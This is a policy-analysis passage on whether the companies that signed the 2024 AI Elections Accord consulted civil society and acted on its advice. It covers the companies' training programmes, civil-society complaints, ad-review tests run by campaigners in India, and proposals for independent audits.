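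Google's projects spread African fact-checking more widely than the companies' reports suggest. But Google mainly paid for the work, directly or through Full Fact, so it kept Commitment 8 more clearly than Commitment 7. The Ghanaian coalition also started too late for Google to learn much from it before the vote.

### Training programmes across several countries

Microsoft reported the largest training effort. By September 2024, its 150-plus sessions had reached over 4,700 participants in 23 countries, or roughly 30 people per session. Microsoft (2024) had earlier told Warner that it expected nearly one thousand participants by the US election, so attendance was almost five times the forecast. In that letter, Microsoft said it had already given briefings in India, South Africa, Mexico, the United States and Europe, but its September update did not list the 23 countries.

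The sessions taught parties and candidates how opponents might use deceptive AI against them, what Microsoft was doing about it and which of its tools they could use. One tool lets people attach a record of origin to their own pictures and videos. When Microsoft wrote to Warner, campaigns could join the tool's trial only in the United States and the EU, although election authorities and selected news organisations elsewhere could use it. A party in India or South Africa therefore had less practical help available than one in Germany.

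Deepfakes imitate candidates more often than anyone else, and the 4,700 candidates and staff at the briefings could have told Microsoft a great deal about the fakes they faced. Microsoft did not mention asking them. Parties are also not civil society organisations, so the briefings do poorly on the "who" test despite their wide reach.

Google's partnership with the non-profit IFES more clearly included advice to the company, as IFES would report trends and share insights with Google. Isakowitz wrote that IFES had also given security training to people at high risk of attack in 11 countries, including Libya, Nepal, Ecuador and Uganda. But the work concerned hacking, not AI fakes, and the partners had announced it in 2023, before the accord.

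Microsoft and OpenAI also paid for training through their Societal Resilience Fund. Makanju described three of its projects. One taught Americans aged 50 and over about AI, and another improved the Partnership on AI's guidelines for synthetic media. The third paid for work abroad through International IDEA, an intergovernmental organisation that supports democracy.

International IDEA's *AI for Electoral Actors* sets out a plan for five workshops for election authorities, civil society and the media. The first took place in Kuala Lumpur on 18–20 November 2024, for participants from Asia and the Pacific. The second, in Tirana on 3–5 December, covered the Western Balkans and Eastern Europe. The third, in Johannesburg on 7–8 April 2025, was mainly for English-speaking African countries. International IDEA called it the first of 2025, so the last two, planned for Panama City and Dakar, could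 only have taken place later. It did not publish attendance figures.

The workshops came too late to do much for the 2024 elections. Only two of the five took place within the accord's term, both after the US vote. South Africans had voted more than ten months before the Johannesburg workshop. The training may still help with later elections, but it could not inform the companies' decisions during the year the accord covered.

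The workshops were a more promising way for signatories to learn from participants than Microsoft's briefings were. International IDEA invited participants to describe how AI was affecting elections in their own countries, and it published summaries of what they said. Any signatory could learn from those summaries, but neither of the funders, Microsoft and OpenAI, has reported doing so. International IDEA presented the workshops as a way to educate the participants.

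Truepic makes software for proving that pictures are genuine. In July 2024, it supported election observers in Venezuela from the Carter Center, a US non-profit, who used the software to record verifiable images around the country. The Carter Center had never used such technology before. Its staff could have told Truepic how well the software worked in what the company called a potentially undemocratic election, but Truepic reported only what it had supplied.

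## Did the consultations change what the companies did, and did they continue after 2024?

TikTok made the clearest claim that outside advice had changed its rules. In its September 2024 entry for the AI Elections Accord, it said it had tightened its policies on misinformation, foreign influence, hate speech and misleading AI content "based on some of" the input it received from independent experts. TikTok had already banned AI fakes of public officials making endorsements, and it now also banned fakes of people harassing, degrading, endorsing or condemning a public figure, fakes of crisis events, and fakes that imitate a news organisation or another authoritative source. It did not name the experts or say who had proposed which rule.

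ElevenLabs made a weaker claim. It had told Warner that it was working with US and UK groups on its prohibited-use rules. Its progress update listed bans on political advertising, voter suppression and impersonating candidates, but did not credit any of them to an outside group. It described the collaboration as work on AI safety and on "raising awareness around deepfakes". The company also banned users reported from India, but in doing so it was enforcing existing rules.

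OpenAI did not report what the research labs and journalism non-profits found when they tested its image detector, or whether it changed the detector as a result. OpenAI later previewed a public tool that checks images for a hidden watermark and for records of origin, according to its *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), but did not connect this tool to the earlier testing.

Meta said external experts had joined its red-teaming exercises, in which people try to make a model misbehave to find its weaknesses. It did not name the experts or any weakness they found. None of the four companies identified an adviser who could confirm its account.

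### Why outsiders could not check

The Brennan Center blamed the accord's design. Civil society groups were not parties to the accord, and neither they nor any other independent body had a right to audit the signatories' claims. The companies had also not agreed on how to measure progress, so each decided what to report. They could have measured consultation by the number of groups each company met in each region, or the share of those groups' recommendations it adopted.

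An auditor could have asked TikTok for its notes from meetings with experts and compared the meeting dates with the dates of the new rules. Outsiders have no right to those notes, so they cannot confirm or refute TikTok's claim.

Independent testing was difficult too. CyberScoop's *AI companies promise to protect our elections* (2024) reports that OpenAI prohibited outside researchers from circumventing its safeguards unless the company supported their work. Researchers could apply to join its network of testers, but OpenAI set the terms. More than 350 people from industry, universities and the media had signed an open letter asking AI companies to protect such good-faith research.

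### What civil society groups said

The Global Coalition for Tech Justice, an alliance of rights groups and experts convened by Digital Action, asked Meta, Google, TikTok and X in July 2023 to publish election plans for each country. Mona Shtaya of Digital Action told TIME that the companies had largely ignored the request. She said their public statements were often vague and left out details such as the number of moderators for each language and dialect.

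At least 160 groups in 55 countries repeated the complaint in a joint letter in April 2024, two months after the accord's launch. They wrote that the companies had failed to take adequate measures "despite our and many others' engagement". When TIME asked for comment, TikTok, Google and Meta referred to their published plans for particular elections, including India's. X did not respond.

Some of the companies' partners supported the campaign. The public signatories in the Global Coalition for Tech Justice's *Campaign asks for the 2024 Year of Democracy campaign* include Media Monitoring Africa, which had signed the South African framework with Google, Meta and TikTok, and WITNESS, which had advised TikTok on its videos. These groups were evidently not convinced that the companies they had worked with were doing enough. Later in 2024 the Global Coalition for Tech Justice (2024) asked advertisers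 to put pressure on the platforms.

South Africa had one of the better arrangements, but Deenik, who wrote about the Democratising Big Tech campaign there, was also unimpressed. After the 2024 election, Deenik concluded that "platforms may ignore us individually" and that African groups would have more power if they acted together.

Meta, a signatory, closed CrowdTangle against the advice of many groups. Journalists and researchers used the tool to track misinformation on Facebook and Instagram. TIME reports that Meta announced the closure in March 2024, and that the Mozilla Foundation and 140 other organisations condemned it as a threat to election integrity. Commitment 7 allowed this, but the closure made it harder for civil society to collect the kind of information that the companies had promised to seek.

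WITNESS wrote in Tech Policy Press that its partners around the world had consistently reported since 2018 that they lacked timely and reliable tools for identifying deceptive AI media. The Reuters Institute's *Spotting the deepfakes in this year of elections* (2024) shows how easily such tools can fail. After testers lowered the resolution of a well-known deepfake of President Obama and cut off its ending, a detector classified it as "not a deepfake". A fact-checker who receives a clip through a messaging app may have a similarly poor copy.

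Microsoft worked with TrueMedia, another signatory, to offer governments, journalists and civil society free access to detection software, although it did not credit the idea to outside advice. Looking back on 2025, WITNESS wrote in Tech Policy Press that the ability to detect AI fakes and respond to them was still lagging.

### Testing the platforms with Indian adverts

Two groups of campaigners tested how platforms handled election adverts in India. Ekō's *Meta approves series of violent, inflammatory, Islamophobic AI-generated ads targeting voters* (2024) reports the test that used AI images. Ekō, which campaigns on corporate accountability, worked with India Civil Watch International. Between 8 and 13 May 2024 they submitted 22 adverts to Meta from new Facebook accounts set up outside India. The texts were in English, Hindi, Bengali, Gujarati and Kannada, and some called for violence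 against Muslims or for the execution of an opposition politician. Each advert had an image made with Stable Diffusion, Midjourney or DALL·E.

Meta approved 14 of the 22 adverts within 24 hours and did not label any of them as AI-generated. It rejected five for hate speech or incitement, and three because they might be political adverts, which need prior authorisation. The researchers found they could get some rejected adverts approved by changing a few words or the picture. They withdrew all the adverts before publication, so no Facebook user saw them.

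The second test is described in *YouTube approves disinformation ads in India ahead of general election*. Global Witness and the digital rights group Access Now submitted 48 adverts in English, Hindi and Telugu with false claims about fraud and voting procedures, and YouTube approved them all. The test did not specifically involve AI. YouTube had rejected prohibited adverts in a similar test before the 2022 US midterm elections, so its protection was apparently weaker in India. The two groups asked YouTube to consult civil society, journalists and fact-checkers and to use their feedback in its policies.

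Both companies objected that the researchers had withdrawn the adverts too early. Google said its later checks could still have blocked them. A Meta spokesperson told the news site Storyboard18 that the company reviews adverts before and after they go live, and that it could not comment on the claims because the researchers had deleted the adverts immediately. The objection is fair, since both tests measured only the first stage of review, but an advert can do damage in the hours before a later check removes it.

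In its reply to Ekō, Meta also mentioned that it had signed the Tech Accord. But many of the images, such as a picture of a burning mosque, probably did not meet the accord's definition of deceptive election content.

A failed test also cannot prove that a company consulted nobody. A company may listen to Indian groups and write a sensible rule, then fail to enforce it because its software handles Gujarati badly or it employs too few reviewers. All 14 approved adverts broke rules that Meta had already written, which suggests weak enforcement. A company could also pass such a test without ever having met an Indian campaigner.

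One part of Ekō's test does bear on whether Meta used outside advice. India prohibits campaigning in the 48 hours before each phase of voting. In April, more than 30 Indian and international organisations asked platforms to stop election adverts during this "silence period". A month later, Ekō scheduled its adverts for those hours, and Meta accepted most of them. Meta replied that advertisers were responsible for obeying the law, and that it removed adverts when the election commission reported them. The groups had asked it to act before any report. Meta did not mention their request, so there is no sign that it considered the idea and had a reason for rejecting it.

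### The case for voluntary and private exchange

Company officials argued that people should judge them by results. Dave Leichtman of Microsoft told CyberScoop in May 2024 that he was confident the signatories would meet their commitments, and hoped the Brennan Center would agree after the election. David Vorhaus of Google said the company did not necessarily "have all of this right" and welcomed outside scrutiny. Some independent experts were also supportive, including Nicole Schneidman of the non-profit Protect Democracy, who saw good commitments in the accord and hoped the companies would follow through.

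There are also good reasons to keep some consultations private. The Global Coalition for Tech Justice itself withheld the names of some members "for security or other reasons". An activist living under a hostile government may speak to a company only if the meeting stays private, and publishing a discussion of which fakes escape detection could help the people who make them.

A company could still report how many groups it had met in each region, what subjects they raised and how many suggestions it adopted, without identifying anyone. The coalition asked for something similar when it urged companies to report the amount of "meaningful engagement" in a standard format. The signatories' reports included almost none of this information, and the need to protect vulnerable partners cannot explain why TikTok did not disclose the members of a US advisory group.

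### After the accord's term

The Munich Security Conference organised two follow-up events, according to its page on the AI Elections Accord. In November 2024, signatories met "high-level decision-makers" in Rio de Janeiro. The conference did not mention civil society participants, though the meeting gave companies a chance to hear from people outside the US and Europe. In February 2025, after the accord's term had ended, the conference and the Democracy and Culture Foundation held a roundtable in Munich for 25 people from technology companies, government, universities and civil society. This was closer to what Commitment 7 describes, but with four groups sharing 25 seats, it could include only a few people from civil society, and the conference did not report any advice they gave.

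The companies do not seem to have renewed the accord. In April 2026, Tim Harper of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US non-profit, told The American Prospect (2026) that platforms should "re-up" their 2024 commitments. Two months later, in Verified Voting's *A Call to Tech Companies* (2026), 24 US organisations asked companies to "commit, or re-commit" to the accord for future elections. They also wrote that several platforms had cut back their election programmes in the previous 18 months and now relied more on notes written by users than on professional fact-checking. Fact-checkers had been among the companies' most regular outside contacts, so such cuts also remove a source of information.

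In *Chairman Warner Shares Responses from AI Companies* (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2024), Senator Warner complained that few companies gave victims of impersonation a clear way to report it. In March 2026 he wrote to 17 companies, at least nine of which had signed the accord, counting TikTok's US business. In the letter, published in *Warner Pushes Tech Companies to Take Action Against Deepfakes, Maliciously Manipulated Media* (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026), he called the accord imperfect but counted it among the few meaningful protections before the US midterm elections.

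Warner now asked AI companies for "rapid-response" channels so that independent media and civil society could use their detection tools to check suspicious files. Like his 2024 questions, this was mainly a request for the companies to help others. But the companies could also learn from it, because every file sent in would show them a fake in circulation, much as the Deepfakes Analysis Unit's reports did for ElevenLabs. By October, senior Democratic lawmakers were again asking for stronger safeguards, according to *Democrats warn tech firms of election security ‘backsliding’ ahead of midterms* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

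The Brennan Center's experience suggests that some AI companies sought little advice. In an interview with Hendrix (2026), *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*, the centre's vice president, Lawrence Norden, said no AI firm had ever consulted it before it contacted all the major ones itself, on the day it published a new study in August 2026. He said those that had replied were willing to talk.

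In the study, the chatbots disputed every election conspiracy theory the researchers put to them, but every image tool produced some deceptive pictures. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that most chatbots also could not recognise AI-made media, even when they had created it themselves. When the centre retested the image tools in October, only one company had improved (EconoTimes, *Brennan Center Finds Only One Company Improved Election Safeguards*, 2026), though two months is a short time to change a product. On 20 October, OpenAI announced that requests for images of election interference would produce cartoon-like drawings instead of realistic pictures. This change addresses one of the study's concerns, but OpenAI did not say what had prompted it.

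Outside the United States, OpenAI's plans for 2026 mainly covered Brazil, where it arranged to show vote counts from the Associated Press, an American news agency. The other election partners it named were also American. None of these arrangements included consulting Brazilian civil society about risk, although local groups had useful knowledge. The OECD's *AI-Generated Political Deepfakes Spread Misinformation Ahead of Brazil's Election* (2026) summarises a study by the fact-checking agency Lupa and the Brazilian institution FAAP, which found at least 40 viral AI-made political videos and images between February and June. Detection tools often failed to identify them.

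Brazil used a legal requirement to obtain a public, country-specific plan from OpenAI, which the Global Coalition for Tech Justice had demanded of the platforms in 2023. OpenAI (2026) explains that an order from Brazil's electoral court sets requirements for certain internet companies, and that its plan covers safeguards, policies and ways to report content. Government authorities have a dedicated portal, while candidates and parties must use an ordinary reporting form. The order secured the disclosure and the government portal, but a legal duty to publish a plan does not require a company to consult independent groups.

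### Proposed remedies

Just Security called for safety advisory councils and also suggested that companies work with groups modelled on the advisory networks of the Christchurch Call and the Freedom Online Coalition. Unlike a single roundtable, a council lets outsiders advise a company regularly, but it would do less to show whether the company used the advice. TikTok already had such a group for the US election, and outsiders could not trace its influence. To do much better, a council would need members from many countries and the right to publish its recommendations with the company's answers.

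The Brennan Center proposed that signatories pay into a common fund for independent audits, supervised by a board of academics and civil society experts. Auditors could read confidential notes and confirm that a consultation had influenced a rule without exposing the people consulted. Pooling the money would also make each auditor less dependent on the company under review. The Global Network Initiative, which brings companies together with outside groups to protect free expression and privacy, is a precedent. It began its fifth round of company assessments in 2024 and opened them to broader participation, according to its *GNI Releases 2024 Annual Report*.

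The centre also wanted civil society to help write any future accord and to evaluate companies regularly. Civil society co-authors could have insisted on a definition of "global" or a minimum number of regions. But large, well-funded organisations might take most of the seats, and groups might find it harder to criticise an agreement they had helped to write. Of the three remedies, regular evaluations would best show whether the advice changed anything, but only if the drafters had first agreed what to measure.
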